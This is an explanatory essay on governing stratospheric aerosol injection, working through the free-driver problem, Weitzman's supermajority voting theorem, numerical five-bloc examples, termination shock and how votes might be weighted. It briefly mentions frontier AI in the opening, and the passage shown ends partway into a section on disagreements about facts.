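# Voting rules, compensation and agreements to restrain unilateral solar geoengineering, and their use for frontier AI

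## The free-driver problem and three tests for a remedy

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is a proposed method of cooling the Earth by releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the upper atmosphere. It is the most studied form of solar geoengineering, which would reflect more sunlight back to space, and no government has yet deployed it. One country might be able to afford SAI alone, but it would affect the whole planet. Economists therefore treat the amount of cooling as a collective choice among countries that want different amounts. The proposed remedies include voting rules, payments to the countries most likely to deploy SAI, compensation for regions that suffer from it, and agreements among the few states able to deploy it. Some of this thinking may also apply to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) if one developer or state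 can impose its choice on everyone else.

### How the cooling works and what it costs

In the leading proposal, aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and closer to 20 km in the tropics. There the gas turns into droplets of sulfuric acid, which scatter a little of the incoming sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo threw 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and global average temperature fell by 0.3 to 0.5 °C by the middle of the next year, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review of the science for policymakers. Volcanic cooling fades within a few years as the particles fall out, so lasting cooling would need continued injections. If the flights stopped, temperatures would return in a decade or two to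 roughly where they would have been without SAI.

The Royal Society estimates that solar geoengineering would cost a few tens of billions of US dollars a year for each degree of cooling, including development. One degree would take about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes; London Heathrow handles about 650 take-offs a day. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on geoengineering and asset prices, puts the cost of addressing climate change by the usual means at around $1 trillion a year. Geoengineering is cheaper because it needs relatively little material and doesn't require rebuilding the energy system. The flights would carry about ten million tonnes a year, roughly what Pinatubo released in a single eruption. None of these figures includes the harm that the cooling itself might do.

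That harm would not fall evenly. If aircraft released similar amounts in both hemispheres, the pattern of cooling would broadly match that of greenhouse warming, with some regional differences. But for each degree of cooling, dimming the sun reduces global rainfall more than cutting greenhouse gases does, and climate models disagree about which regions would lose out. Injecting only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could also cause large changes in tropical rains. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, climate risk could fall globally but could rise in some regions. Countries also start from different climates, so a hot, low-lying country facing floods and failing harvests may want a lot of cooling, while a cold one may want none.

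### Free riding and free driving

Cutting emissions is a free-rider problem. Each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so each has a reason to do too little. Cheap geoengineering creates the opposite risk, that a "free driver" will do too much. A free driver is the actor that wants the most of a cheap intervention affecting everyone, and can impose that level alone.

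*Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "free driver" to a 2012 policy paper by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), by Weitzman, a Harvard economist, introduced the formal model. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it, one person's use leaves no less for others, and more of it is better for nearly everyone. A public bad, such as pollution, is also shared by everyone, but more of it is worse for nearly everyone. Cooling fits neither description, so Weitzman called it a "gob" (short for good-or-bad), meaning something shared by all that is good for some and bad for others, depending on the amount. A state's ideal point is the level of cooling it prefers to every other level. More cooling benefits the state up to that point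 and harms it beyond.

The two problems therefore require different agreements. Governments negotiating over emissions have to divide a large cost, and they have repeatedly failed to do so. SAI costs so little that governments can ignore the expense, but they still disagree about how much of it to use. Weitzman found some hope in this because a vote can settle the amount without any payments, and he based his supermajority rule on that idea. But the rule works only if the free driver accepts the result of a vote that it could ignore.

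### Five blocs and one level of cooling

To illustrate the incentives, suppose the world consists of five blocs of equal population, A to E, whose ideal points are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling. Each bloc loses 0.75 for every degree of cooling above its ideal point and 0.25 for every degree below it. These numbers are not estimates of what any real country wants, and the units of loss are arbitrary.

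The losses take the form Weitzman used. If the actual level of cooling is y and a bloc's ideal point is x, its loss is λ(y − x) when there is too much cooling and (1 − λ)(x − y) when there is too little. The overshoot weight, λ, is the share of the combined per-unit penalty that falls on too much cooling. Weitzman set it "somewhat arbitrarily" at 3/4 because he thought too much geoengineering was more dangerous than too little. He compared this to a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. He allowed that too little geoengineering could be the worse mistake in some scenarios, and he offered no strong defence of giving every country the same pair of penalties. Treating cooling as a single number is a further simplification, because its effects depend heavily on where the aircraft fly.

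| Bloc | Ideal point (°C) | Loss with no deployment | Loss if E acts alone (1.5 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.975 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.525 |
| E | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.750 | 3.375 |

Suppose each bloc can deploy as much as it likes at no cost, and nobody can undo anyone else's cooling. If cooling starts at 0.5 °C, which is C's ideal point, D can add 0.3 °C to reach its own, and E can then add another 0.7 °C. The process stops at 1.5 °C because E has what it wants and the other four, who want less, cannot remove any cooling. No lower level is stable, because E would always top it up. The unregulated outcome is therefore the highest ideal point in the group, whatever the others want and however many of them there are. The cooling doesn't have to be free for this to happen. In the example, E would still go to 1.5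 °C at any price below 0.25 per degree, which is what each extra degree is worth to it.

Compared with no deployment, E gains 0.375 by acting alone and the other blocs together lose 3.0, eight times as much. Even D, which wants a fair amount of cooling, would prefer none to E's level. These comparisons depend on the overshoot weight, λ. With these ideal points, total losses are higher under E's choice than under no deployment when λ is above 0.4, and lower when it is below. Weitzman noted that the free driver's level might in some cases be better for the world than no geoengineering, but in his model everyone except the free driver still gets more cooling than they want.

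Laboratory games produce free driving. In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues had groups of six teams choose a common level for real money. The groups averaged 9.8, although 6 was best for them jointly and the highest ideal point of any team was 10. Cherry and colleagues got 10.01 in a similar game with groups of three, but the player with the highest ideal point supplied only 6.4 of it. The others supplied the rest, against their predicted interest.

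The free-driver result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can reverse the cooling. Weitzman assumed this because counter-geoengineering, such as spraying particles that absorb sunlight and warm the air, would be difficult. He expected no settled outcome if any country could freely undo another's work. Abatayo and colleagues tested a version of this by letting some groups apply negative amounts of geoengineering. The power to reverse cooling restrained the free driver, but in this experiment it left groups worse off than free driving did. The average level fell to 5.97, almost exactly the joint optimum of 6, but the groups earned only 34 per cent of what they could have earned, against 82 per cent when nobody could reverse anything. Part of the loss came from players paying to cancel each other out. More of it came from bad coordination, with the level at 6 in only 4.4 per cent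 of rounds and at or below zero in about 23 per cent.

Some scholars doubt that a real state would act alone. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) criticises Weitzman's game for leaving out sanctions and counter-geoengineering, both of which might make a state hesitate. According to *The Geoengineering Put*, a credible threat of unilateral deployment could also lead other countries to organise a joint deployment first. A free driver can still do harm in these cases, because a threat that others believe can change the outcome even if the state never carries it out.

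### Truthful reporting, participation and compliance

Any remedy has to bring cooling below the level the free driver would choose, without a higher authority to command governments. Three tests help judge whether it can.

The first test is truthful reporting, because a scheme has to rely on what governments say about their wishes and losses. A scheme passes if no state gains by misstating its ideal point or its losses. Suppose a rule sets cooling at the average of the five reported ideal points. Honest reports give 0.6 °C. But if E claims to want 6 °C while the others stay honest, the average becomes 1.5 °C, and E gets the cooling it wants without deploying on its own. B and C are tempted to do the opposite and report zero. If E can exaggerate without limit, it can offset their low reports, and the averaging rule produces the same cooling as free driving.

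A rule that takes the middle report avoids this. If everyone reports honestly, cooling is set at C's 0.5 °C. E gains nothing by exaggerating, because C's report is in the middle whether E reports 1.5 °C or 6 °C. Understating could only move cooling further from E's ideal. The same reasoning holds for A and B in the other direction. Weitzman pointed out that rules that choose the report at a fixed position in the ranking resist manipulation even by coordinated groups of voters, provided that each voter has a single ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction.

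The participation test is whether each state whose consent is needed does at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. Under the middle-report rule, A, B, C and D all do better than under E's unilateral choice, but E has no reason to join, because it loses 0.25 at 0.5 °C of cooling and nothing if it stays out and deploys alone. In the basic model, any agreement on a lower level of cooling has this problem, because the free driver can reach its own ideal point without an agreement. It would join only if a payment made joining more attractive, or if sanctions or counter-geoengineering made staying out less so. Bloc A does so badly without an agreement that it would accept almost any limit on E, so its signature is little evidence that a scheme restrains anyone.

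A scheme passes the third test, compliance, if a member does better by keeping to a decision than by breaking it. Suppose the other four blocs offer E 0.5, measured in the same units as losses, to give up deployment entirely. E would lose 0.375 by going without cooling, so it is better off accepting, and the offer passes the participation test. But if the money arrives in advance, E can keep it and deploy anyway. Paying E year by year, and only while it holds back, would remove that temptation. E would still have an incentive to claim that going without cooling costs it far more than 0.375, and the other blocs, who stand to avoid losses of 3.0, might believe it. Paying likely deployers to hold back can therefore pass the participation test and still fail the test of truthful reporting or compliance.

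Penalties are the other way to secure compliance. Under the middle-report rule, a penalty above 0.25 would stop E from deploying the extra degree if E expected it to be imposed. Weitzman's proposal included an executive body that could impose such penalties, but he conceded that there were "very few precedents" for binding international votes.

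## Weitzman's supermajority rule

Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of cooling, with a high threshold for raising it and a low one for reducing it. He proved that this rule selects the level with the smallest total loss if every country's losses have the same simple shape.

### Two errors and one threshold

Weitzman's comparison with a criminal trial uses the statistical distinction between type I errors, which are false positives such as wrongful convictions, and type II errors, which are false negatives such as wrongful acquittals. His starting hypothesis was that geoengineering is undesirable, so cooling a country that doesn't want it is a type I error, and withholding cooling from a country that wants it is a type II error. The overshoot weight, λ, is the type I share of the combined penalty, so at λ = 3/4 the penalty for unwanted cooling is three times the penalty for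 withheld cooling.

Suppose first that the world can only choose between deploying and not deploying, and that a share s of its people want deployment while the rest oppose it. If the world deploys, each opponent loses λ, an average of λ(1 − s) per person worldwide. If it doesn't, each supporter loses 1 − λ, an average of (1 − λ)s. Deployment does less harm when λ(1 − s) < (1 − λ)s, which simplifies to s > λ. If each opponent would lose three times what each supporter would gain, it takes three supporters to outweigh one opponent, so λ is 3/4 and deployment should need three-quarters of the vote.

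Weitzman's theorem extends this reasoning to any level of cooling. A graph of each country's loss is a V with its lowest point at the ideal point, x. The right arm has slope λ and the left arm 1 − λ, so the right arm is steeper when λ is above 1/2. Economists call the sharp corner a kink. All citizens of a country have the same ideal point and each has one vote, so it makes no difference whether they vote individually or their government casts all their votes as a bloc. Weitzman then added up everyone's losses. For a level of cooling y, the social loss is

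L(y) = λ × (the sum of y − x over people with x ≤ y) + (1 − λ) × (the sum of x − y over people with x > y)

This is a utilitarian sum, in which a unit of loss counts the same whoever bears it. The best level, y*, minimizes L(y).

### The theorem and its proof

Let F(y) be the share of voters whose ideal point is at or below y, and let F−(y) be the share whose ideal point is strictly below y. Under Weitzman's rule, any rise in cooling needs the approval of at least a share λ of voters, and any cut needs at least 1 − λ. A level is a voting equilibrium if it beats or ties with every other level in a head-to-head vote. According to the theorem, a level of cooling minimises the social loss if and only if it is a voting equilibrium. Both are true exactly when

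F−(y*) ≤ 1 − λ ≤ F(y*)

The right-hand inequality follows from a very small rise in cooling from y. The people whose ideal point is at or below y, a share F(y), get more cooling than they want, and each loses λ per extra degree. Everyone else moves closer to their ideal point and gains 1 − λ per degree. The net change in loss per head is λF(y) − (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)) per degree, which simplifies to F(y) − (1 − λ). A small rise therefore doesn't reduce the loss when F(y) is at least 1 − λ.

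A very small cut helps the people whose ideal point is strictly below y, a share F−(y), and harms everyone else. By the same arithmetic, it does not reduce the total loss when F−(y) is at most 1 − λ. When both inequalities hold, no small change in either direction reduces the total loss. No large change does either, because each further rise carries more people past their ideal points, so the curve of social loss is bowl-shaped, with no second dip.

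If someone proposes a level higher than y*, everyone whose ideal point is at or below y* votes against it. They make up at least 1 − λ of the electorate, so at most a share λ votes in favour, which is at best a tie. If someone proposes a lower level, only people with ideal points strictly below y* can support it, and they make up at most 1 − λ. The converse also holds, because a level that survives every vote must survive votes on very small increases and cuts, which requires the same two inequalities.

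At λ = 1/2, too much cooling is as bad as too little, and rises and cuts both need half the votes. The middle ideal point then wins, as in the median-voter theorem. As λ goes up, the winning position in Weitzman's version moves down the ranking of ideal points. His theorem also implies that a body requiring three-quarters of the votes for any rise is acting as if each unit of excess did three times the harm of each unit of shortfall.

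### The rule applied to the five blocs

With λ = 3/4, a rise needs 75 per cent of the votes and a cut needs 25 per cent. The five blocs from the earlier example have equal populations, so each casts 20 per cent.

| Level of cooling (°C) | Share with a lower ideal point, F− | Share with an ideal point at or below it, F | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 0.750 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 0.700 |
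| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0.925 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% | 1.450 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 100% | 3.375 |

Only 0.2 °C meets the condition, since 25 per cent lies between 20 and 40. Starting from no cooling, a rise to 0.2 °C wins the votes of B, C, D and E, or 80 per cent, and passes. A further rise to 0.5 °C wins only C, D and E, or 60 per cent, and fails. A cut from 0.2 °C back to zero wins only A's 20 per cent, so it also fails. The total loss at 0.2 °C is 0.70, the lowest of any level. This is only 0.05 less than the loss with no deployment, so most of the benefit comes from stopping E, and a ban that E obeyed would do almost as well.

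The order of proposals doesn't affect where voting ends, provided that any member can call another vote. B prefers 0.25 °C to no cooling, because it would lose 0.0375 instead of 0.05, so a proposal to go straight from zero to 0.25 °C would pass with 80 per cent. But A and B both prefer 0.2 °C to 0.25 °C, and their combined 40 per cent is more than enough to pass a cut.

Weitzman also wanted a rule that would adjust to changing preferences. If further warming raised every bloc's ideal point by half a degree, the same votes would raise cooling to 0.7 °C without negotiations over a new treaty. The consortium of oil companies that produced Iran's oil adopted a similar method in 1954 to set the country's annual output. Each company had a fixed share of the votes, and the consortium chose the highest output such that companies with at least 70 per cent of the votes had asked for at least that much.

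### Why misreporting does not pay

If everyone in the world were lined up by ideal point, from lowest to highest, the supermajority rule would give the person a quarter of the way along exactly what they want. In the example, that person lives in B. Weitzman noted that his rule belongs to a class that the economist Hervé Moulin discussed as "positional dictator" mechanisms. The name refers to a place in the ranking, and a different country may occupy it if preferences change.

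If governments report their ideal points and the rule picks the second-lowest of the five, no government gains by misreporting, for the same reason as under the middle-report rule. B already gets its ideal, A could only raise the result by misreporting, and C, D and E could only lower it.

A group also cannot benefit all its members by misstating their wishes. To raise the result, A or B would have to overstate its wishes, and any rise harms both. To lower it, at least one of B, C, D and E would have to understate its wishes, and any cut harms all four.

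This resistance to manipulation is unusual. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, if voters may rank three or more options in any order, every rule for choosing among them gives some voter a reason to lie in some situation, unless the same voter always decides. Weitzman's rule avoids the problem because his model limits the rankings voters can have. For example, nobody in it would put both 0 and 1.5 °C ahead of 0.5 °C.

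Side payments can undo the protection against groups. A loses 0.15 at 0.2 °C of cooling, while B would lose only 0.05 if cooling fell to zero. A could pay B 0.1 to vote for a cut, and both would be better off. C, D and E would together lose 0.15, so they could outbid that offer, but they would be paying B to vote as it already intended. Weitzman's model leaves out side payments, but in a real assembly others would have reason to buy the votes of countries close to the deciding position.

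Without vote-buying, the rule gives governments no reason to misreport their ideal points. They don't report how large their losses are, so they can't exaggerate them. But this also means that a country facing catastrophic losses has no more influence than one facing minor losses.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose E is a hot country that loses far more from each missing degree of cooling than the 0.25 in the example. Moving from 0.2 to 0.5 °C raises the losses of A and B by 0.75 each per degree, or 1.5 together, and reduces those of C and D by 0.5 together. The move therefore reduces total loss if E gains more than 1.00 per degree. The best level is 0.5 °C if E's loss per degree is between 1.00 and 2.00, 0.8 °C if it is between 2.00 and 3.00, and 1.5 °C if it is above 3.00. The result of the vote stays at 0.2 °C in every case, because E's ideal point hasn't moved and it still has a fifth of the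 votes. If E's loss is above 3.00 per degree, free driving would therefore be better for the world than the vote.

The mistake can also go the other way. If cooling disrupted A's rains and each degree cost it more than 1.00, the best level of cooling would be zero, because the other four blocs together gain only 1.00 per degree from the first 0.2 °C. They could still outvote A and deploy. Such differences are plausible. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, expect a tropical state facing monsoon disruption to judge a cooling plan differently from an Arctic state worried about permafrost.

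Giving more weight to countries that report having more to lose from each degree could correct for unequal stakes, but it would also give every government a reason to exaggerate. E would claim losses above 3.00 whatever its true losses were. Governments report honestly under the supermajority rule because it ignores the size of their losses, so the rule can't correct for unequal stakes without giving up some of that honesty.

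The best level also depends on how losses grow with distance from the ideal point. Under Weitzman's V-shaped losses, the second degree of unwanted cooling hurts as much as the first. Many economists instead use the square of the distance, so each further degree hurts more than the last. With squared losses of equal weight, the best level is the average of the ideal points. Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, used losses of this kind and found the same result for the level a group of countries likes best, leaving aside the cost of producing it.

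The five blocs' preferred levels of cooling average 0.6 °C, three times what the supermajority rule delivers. The sum of squared distances from those preferred levels is lowest at the average, where it is 1.38. It rises to 1.43 at 0.5 °C, the result of a simple majority, 2.18 at the supermajority's 0.2 °C, 3.18 with no deployment and 5.43 if E acts alone. By this measure, the supermajority rule improves on both no deployment and E acting alone, but a simple majority comes much closer to the best level. However, the comparison leaves out Weitzman's main reason for a supermajority, because squared losses treat too much and too little cooling alike. An assembly also can't simply average the levels that blocs report, because averaging rewards exaggeration.

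Some of the theorem survives these objections. As long as each country likes outcomes less the further they are from its ideal point, voting still settles at the quarter position and no country gains by misreporting. But the assembly can no longer be sure that the result is the best one for the world. Weitzman could only hope that the theorem held approximately for other kinds of preferences.

### Rainfall as well as temperature

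The theorem also requires countries to choose along a single line, from less cooling to more. *Thinking about SG* (Weitzman 2018), a short conference brief, describes an assembly that sets only how much sulfur dioxide aircraft release each year. A real programme would also have to choose where the aircraft fly, because that changes the effect on rainfall. Governments care about both temperature and rainfall. *Strategic dimensions of solar geoengineering* (Heyen and Tavoni 2024), a review of the economics, describes a model by Ricke and colleagues in which regions try to restore both to their levels in the first decade of this century.

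Adding a second dimension can make voting cycle. For example, the five blocs could choose between no deployment, a balanced plan that deploys in both hemispheres and cools by 0.2 °C, and a one-sided plan that deploys in only one and cools by 0.1 °C. The one-sided plan brings B useful rain but weakens C's monsoon.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | One-sided, 0.1 °C | Balanced, 0.2 °C |
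| B | One-sided, 0.1 °C | Balanced, 0.2 °C | None |
| C | Balanced, 0.2 °C | None | One-sided, 0.1 °C |
| D and E | Balanced, 0.2 °C | One-sided, 0.1 °C | None |

The assembly starts with no deployment. B, C, D and E vote for the balanced plan, which passes with 80 per cent. A and B prefer the one-sided plan, which involves less cooling, and their 40 per cent is enough to replace the balanced plan with it. A and C prefer no deployment to the one-sided plan, and their 40 per cent is enough to end it. The assembly is then back at no deployment, and the same votes could follow again. This cycle occurs even though every bloc votes honestly. It arises because C's preferences, unlike those of the other blocs, don't fit on a single line from less cooling to more. If C preferred the one-sided plan to no deployment, voting would stop at the one-sided plan.

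In practice, exhaustion or procedure would end the cycle. The result would then depend on who controlled the agenda, so governments would have reason to fight over that instead. The assembly could vote separately on the amount of cooling and on the balance between hemispheres. This works if a country's preferred amount doesn't depend on the balance chosen. With SAI it probably would, since a country that loses rain under a one-sided plan will want less of that plan. Kim Border and James Jordan proved in 1983 that, for one standard family of preferences linked in this way, any rule that respects a unanimous choice and under which no voter can gain by lying must make a single voter the dictator.

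Even deciding what to vote on is difficult. Nobody can directly measure how much SAI cools the planet, because greenhouse gases, volcanoes and natural variation also affect temperature. Yahav and colleagues propose that governments agree on how much sunlight the particles should keep out, which independent observers could estimate by measuring the particle layer. Three of the paper's four authors work for Stardust, a company developing particles for SAI, so they have an interest in showing that governments could manage it. An assembly could check the measure that Yahav and colleagues propose, but they want the agreed limits to vary by place and time, which brings back the problem of voting on several things at once.

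### A quarter of the votes and a sudden cut

Under Weitzman's proposal, a quarter of the votes can force a reduction in SAI. In the 2018 brief, Weitzman argued that increasing SAI moves the world towards an unknown and riskier strategy, while reducing it moves towards a known and safer one. This is reasonable when SAI is new, but much less so after decades of use, when greenhouse gases may have built up while SAI masked their warming, and nobody has lived in the climate that would follow if it stopped.

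Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow a sudden halt to solar geoengineering. According to Yahav and colleagues, the particles' masking effect would disappear within one to three years. Surface temperatures would respond more slowly, over a decade or two by the Royal Society's estimate. The danger grows with the amount of cooling. Losing 0.2 °C of cooling would be a small disturbance, while losing 1 °C or more could bring several decades' worth of warming in much less time.

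A vote could cause this. Suppose that after a long period of warming, every bloc's ideal point is 1 °C higher than in the original example, so the supermajority rule now holds cooling at 1.2 °C. A severe drought then turns voters in A and B against SAI, and both governments decide they want none. Together they have 40 per cent of the votes, which is enough to end the programme immediately. C, D and E object, but they can't restore it with their 60 per cent. If either A or B changed its mind as temperatures rose, the cooling could resume with 80 per cent of the votes, but by then much of the shock might already have happened.

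Weitzman's loss function leaves this out because it depends only on the level of cooling. A drop in cooling from 1.2 °C to zero produces the same loss whether it takes a weekend or fifty years. A full treatment would add a penalty for the speed of change, probably a larger one for cuts in cooling than for increases.

Limiting how fast cooling can be reduced could keep the low threshold for cuts and avoid most of the shock. A quarter of the votes could start a reduction, but the operator would carry it out gradually. At 0.03 °C a year, ending 1.2 °C of cooling would take forty years. A and B would have to live for decades with cooling they had voted to end, so a slow limit takes away much of the protection the quarter rule was meant to give them. A faster limit would shift more of the harm to C, D and E. The parties would have to agree on the speed in advance, and it could be as contentious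 as the voting threshold.

A speed limit also needs an exception for emergencies, such as evidence that the particles are destroying the ozone layer faster than expected. Someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. Countries that wanted a quick exit would have a reason to call a drought at home an emergency, which again makes honest reporting harder.

If cuts take years, a government that expects to want less cooling later also has a reason to start voting for less now, rather than for the level it currently prefers. Weitzman's analysis leaves this out because it treats each vote as a single choice about the present. Heyen and Tavoni report a related result from a model by Heyen and Lehtomaa, in which three countries look ahead as they form and leave coalitions. The two countries that want the least cooling may accept temporary losses to build a majority that can restrain the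 free driver.

Phasing wouldn't protect against every sudden halt, so a voting rule can remove at most one cause of termination shock. Yahav and colleagues point out that grounded aircraft, broken supply chains, volcanic eruptions or political crises could also interrupt a programme that has to run for decades.

### The proposed assembly and the problem of joining

Weitzman used his theorem to propose a permanent institution, which he called the World Climate Assembly in the 2018 brief. Countries would have votes in proportion to their populations, or on some other basis. The level of cooling could start at zero, and raising it would need three-quarters of the votes, while lowering it would need one-quarter. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that broke them, and a judicial branch would settle disputes. Three-quarters was only an example. The threshold for raising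 the level of cooling would be two-thirds if excess cooling were twice as harmful as too little, and four-fifths if four times as harmful.

Weitzman called the proposal naïve in both papers. When he asked why any country would accept a vote that limited its own freedom to act, he answered, "I do not have a good answer". He then asked what the alternatives were and what theory supported them. In the 2015 model, he simply assumes that the threat of free driving is serious enough to make countries join, and then works out what happens once they have.

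In the example, E would lose 0.325 by joining, compared with 0.25 under the middle-report rule. The stricter rule therefore gives E, the bloc that most needs restraining, even less reason to join. The other four blocs gain a total of 3.0 if E accepts the vote, which is why later proposals consider paying E to join.

Recruiting E wouldn't be enough, because C and D also want more than 0.2 °C. If E accepted the limit and D alone stayed outside, D could raise cooling to its own ideal of 0.8 °C and avoid a loss of 0.15. If D joined as well, C would gain 0.075 by being the only outsider. Three of the five blocs would therefore rather stay out if all the others were bound. Heyen and Tavoni similarly describe the weakness of Weitzman's scheme as too few countries having an incentive to bind themselves. A bloc would still have the same incentive to exceed the limit after joining, so the penalty for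 breaking the rules would have to be greater than 0.325 to deter E.

The prospects for an agreement improve if countries can undo each other's cooling. Ansink and Weikard give the example of two countries with ideal points of −1 and +1, each able to push the level of cooling up or down at a cost that rises with the square of its effort. Each pushes by one unit, so the level stays at zero and each wastes half a unit of value. An agreement to stop would leave the level unchanged and save both countries the cost. In their full model, an agreement that includes every country is stable unless the countries are nearly identical, largely because it avoids this kind of contest.

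That gives free drivers a reason to join that they lack in Weitzman's model. To get this result, Ansink and Weikard had to assume that coalition members can pay each other to stay, that the agreement binds members once they join, and that opponents can reverse cooling. Weitzman's model rules out the last of these.

Weitzman suggested in 2018 that a strict voting rule might look more appealing in a future close to climate catastrophe. Most countries might well agree by then, but the hottest countries would have more to lose by accepting the vote. If E lost 1.00 instead of 0.25 for each missing degree of cooling, it would lose 1.3 instead of 0.325 by joining.

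## Choosing the threshold and the voters

Weitzman's theorem gives a voting threshold for increasing cooling once everyone agrees how much worse too much cooling is than too little. A real assembly would have to negotiate that threshold and decide who votes and how much each vote counts. Its members would disagree about both what SAI does and what climate they want, and the best threshold for one kind of disagreement can be a poor one for the other.

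### What a higher threshold buys and costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off for any group that makes joint decisions. A higher threshold reduces the harm a member suffers from decisions that others take against the member's wishes, and unanimity eliminates it because nobody can be outvoted. But a higher threshold also increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision, steeply so near unanimity, when every member can hold out for something in return. The best threshold minimizes the sum of that harm and effort, and it need not be a majority. For example, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, point out that a university department shouldn't need majority consent to make a pot of coffee.

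SAI complicates this because blocking an increase also does harm. The table splits the five blocs' losses into those from too much cooling and those from too little. Each row pairs a threshold for increases with the matching threshold for cuts.

| Votes needed to raise cooling | Votes needed to cut it | Result (°C) | Loss from too much | Loss from too little | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.5 | 3.375 | 0 | 3.375 |
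| 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1.275 | 0.175 | 1.450 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.325 | 0.925 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Going from three votes to four reduces losses from unwanted cooling by 0.45 and increases losses from withheld cooling by 0.225. Going from four to five reduces the first by only 0.15 and increases the second by 0.2, so unanimity is slightly worse than a four-vote threshold even if negotiation itself causes no losses. It probably would cause some. Cooling of 0.2 °C would leave A worse off by 0.15 and the other blocs better off by 0.2 between them. If all five had to approve it, A could demand nearly all of that gain in exchange for its vote. B, C, D and E could each try the same thing, and the talks might collapse. When four votes are enough, no single bloc has this leverage.

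Hoffer and Niederjohn tested whether people respond to the trade-off. Seventeen groups of five chose how many yes votes a decision would need, then voted on a point on a grid. Players lost money in proportion to the distance between the chosen point and their own ideal, and the group paid a fee for each vote that its proposer collected. Players asked for an average of 2.18 yes votes when distance cost 10 cents a unit and each vote cost $2, and 3.66 when a unit of distance and a vote each cost 50 cents. No group settled on unanimity. Groups with lower thresholds also earned more, but that is weak evidence about SAI because the experimenters charged for every vote and paid nothing to groups that failed to agree.

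### Votes by population, by state or by exposure

Suppose bloc A holds 30 per cent of the votes and B, C, D and E hold 17.5 per cent each. The threshold for an increase is still three-quarters, and every bloc's ideal point is the same as before. Those four blocs now have only 70 per cent of the votes between them, so they can no longer pass 0.2 °C, and there is no deployment. Under a three-quarters threshold, any bloc with more than a quarter of the votes can veto every increase.

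Whether this is a mistake depends on why A has 30 per cent of the votes. If 30 per cent of the world's people live there, no deployment is the best outcome by Weitzman's measure. Averaged over the world's population, the first 0.2 °C would cause a loss of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 per degree in A and a gain of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 per degree elsewhere. If only 20 per cent of the world's people live in A, its extra votes raise the total loss from 0.70 to 0.75.

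Votes in proportion to population therefore fit the theorem best, but they concentrate power. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's people, so together they could block any increase and force any cut. Population votes can also hide minorities within countries. Suppose 45 per cent of the people in C want no cooling, but its government casts all of C's votes for 0.5 °C. With five equal blocs, the assembly still chooses 0.2 °C. If individuals voted, the opponents in C would add 9 per cent of the world's votes to A's 20 per cent, and the total of 29 per cent would be enough to stop deployment.

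One vote per state would follow the diplomatic principle that states are equal, and would give small island states influence they otherwise lack. But if the 193 members of the United Nations each had one vote, any 49 of them could block an increase in cooling, and the 49 least populous have well under 1 per cent of the world's people. Extra votes would help small states mainly if they wanted less cooling, because an island state that wanted more, for fear of rising seas, would still need three-quarters of the votes.

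Weighting votes by exposure to harm addresses the problem of unequal stakes, though deciding which harm to count is difficult. If every error in either direction hurts one bloc five times as much as each of the others, giving that bloc five times as many votes makes the theorem hold again.

| Basis for the votes | A | B, C and D (each) | E | Result (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.2 |
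| A has 30 per cent | 30% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 |
| A's votes doubled for its exposure to lost rain | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
| E's votes multiplied by five for its exposure to heat | 11.1% | 11.1% | 55.6% | 0.5 |

An assembly could use measured quantities, such as days of dangerous heat, so that governments couldn't simply claim to be vulnerable. Governments would still argue over which quantities to use, and each could work out in advance which index gave it the result it wanted. Population and statehood are cruder criteria but leave less to argue about.

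None of these schemes gives a vote to people who aren't yet born, although they would inherit either the warming or the programme that masked it. The assembly could reserve votes for a trustee to represent them. Suppose the trustee has 10 per cent of the votes and each bloc has 18 per cent. If the trustee wants no SAI, it and A have 28 per cent and can block deployment. If the trustee wants more than 0.2 °C, nothing changes, because A and B can still stop any further increase. The reserved votes would matter only if the trustee wanted less SAI, and it isn't clear that future people would want that. They might be glad of a cooler world or resent a programme they couldn't safely stop, and whoever appointed the trustee would be making that judgement for them.

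### When governments disagree about facts

The blocs discussed so far disagree because they want different climates, and more research would not change that. But a government might oppose SAI because it believes the particles would weaken the monsoon, and change its mind if the evidence showed otherwise. A vote settles a conflict of interest by deciding whose wishes prevail, but when voters disagree about facts, each vote is also a piece of evidence, and counting votes can bring the group closer to the truth.

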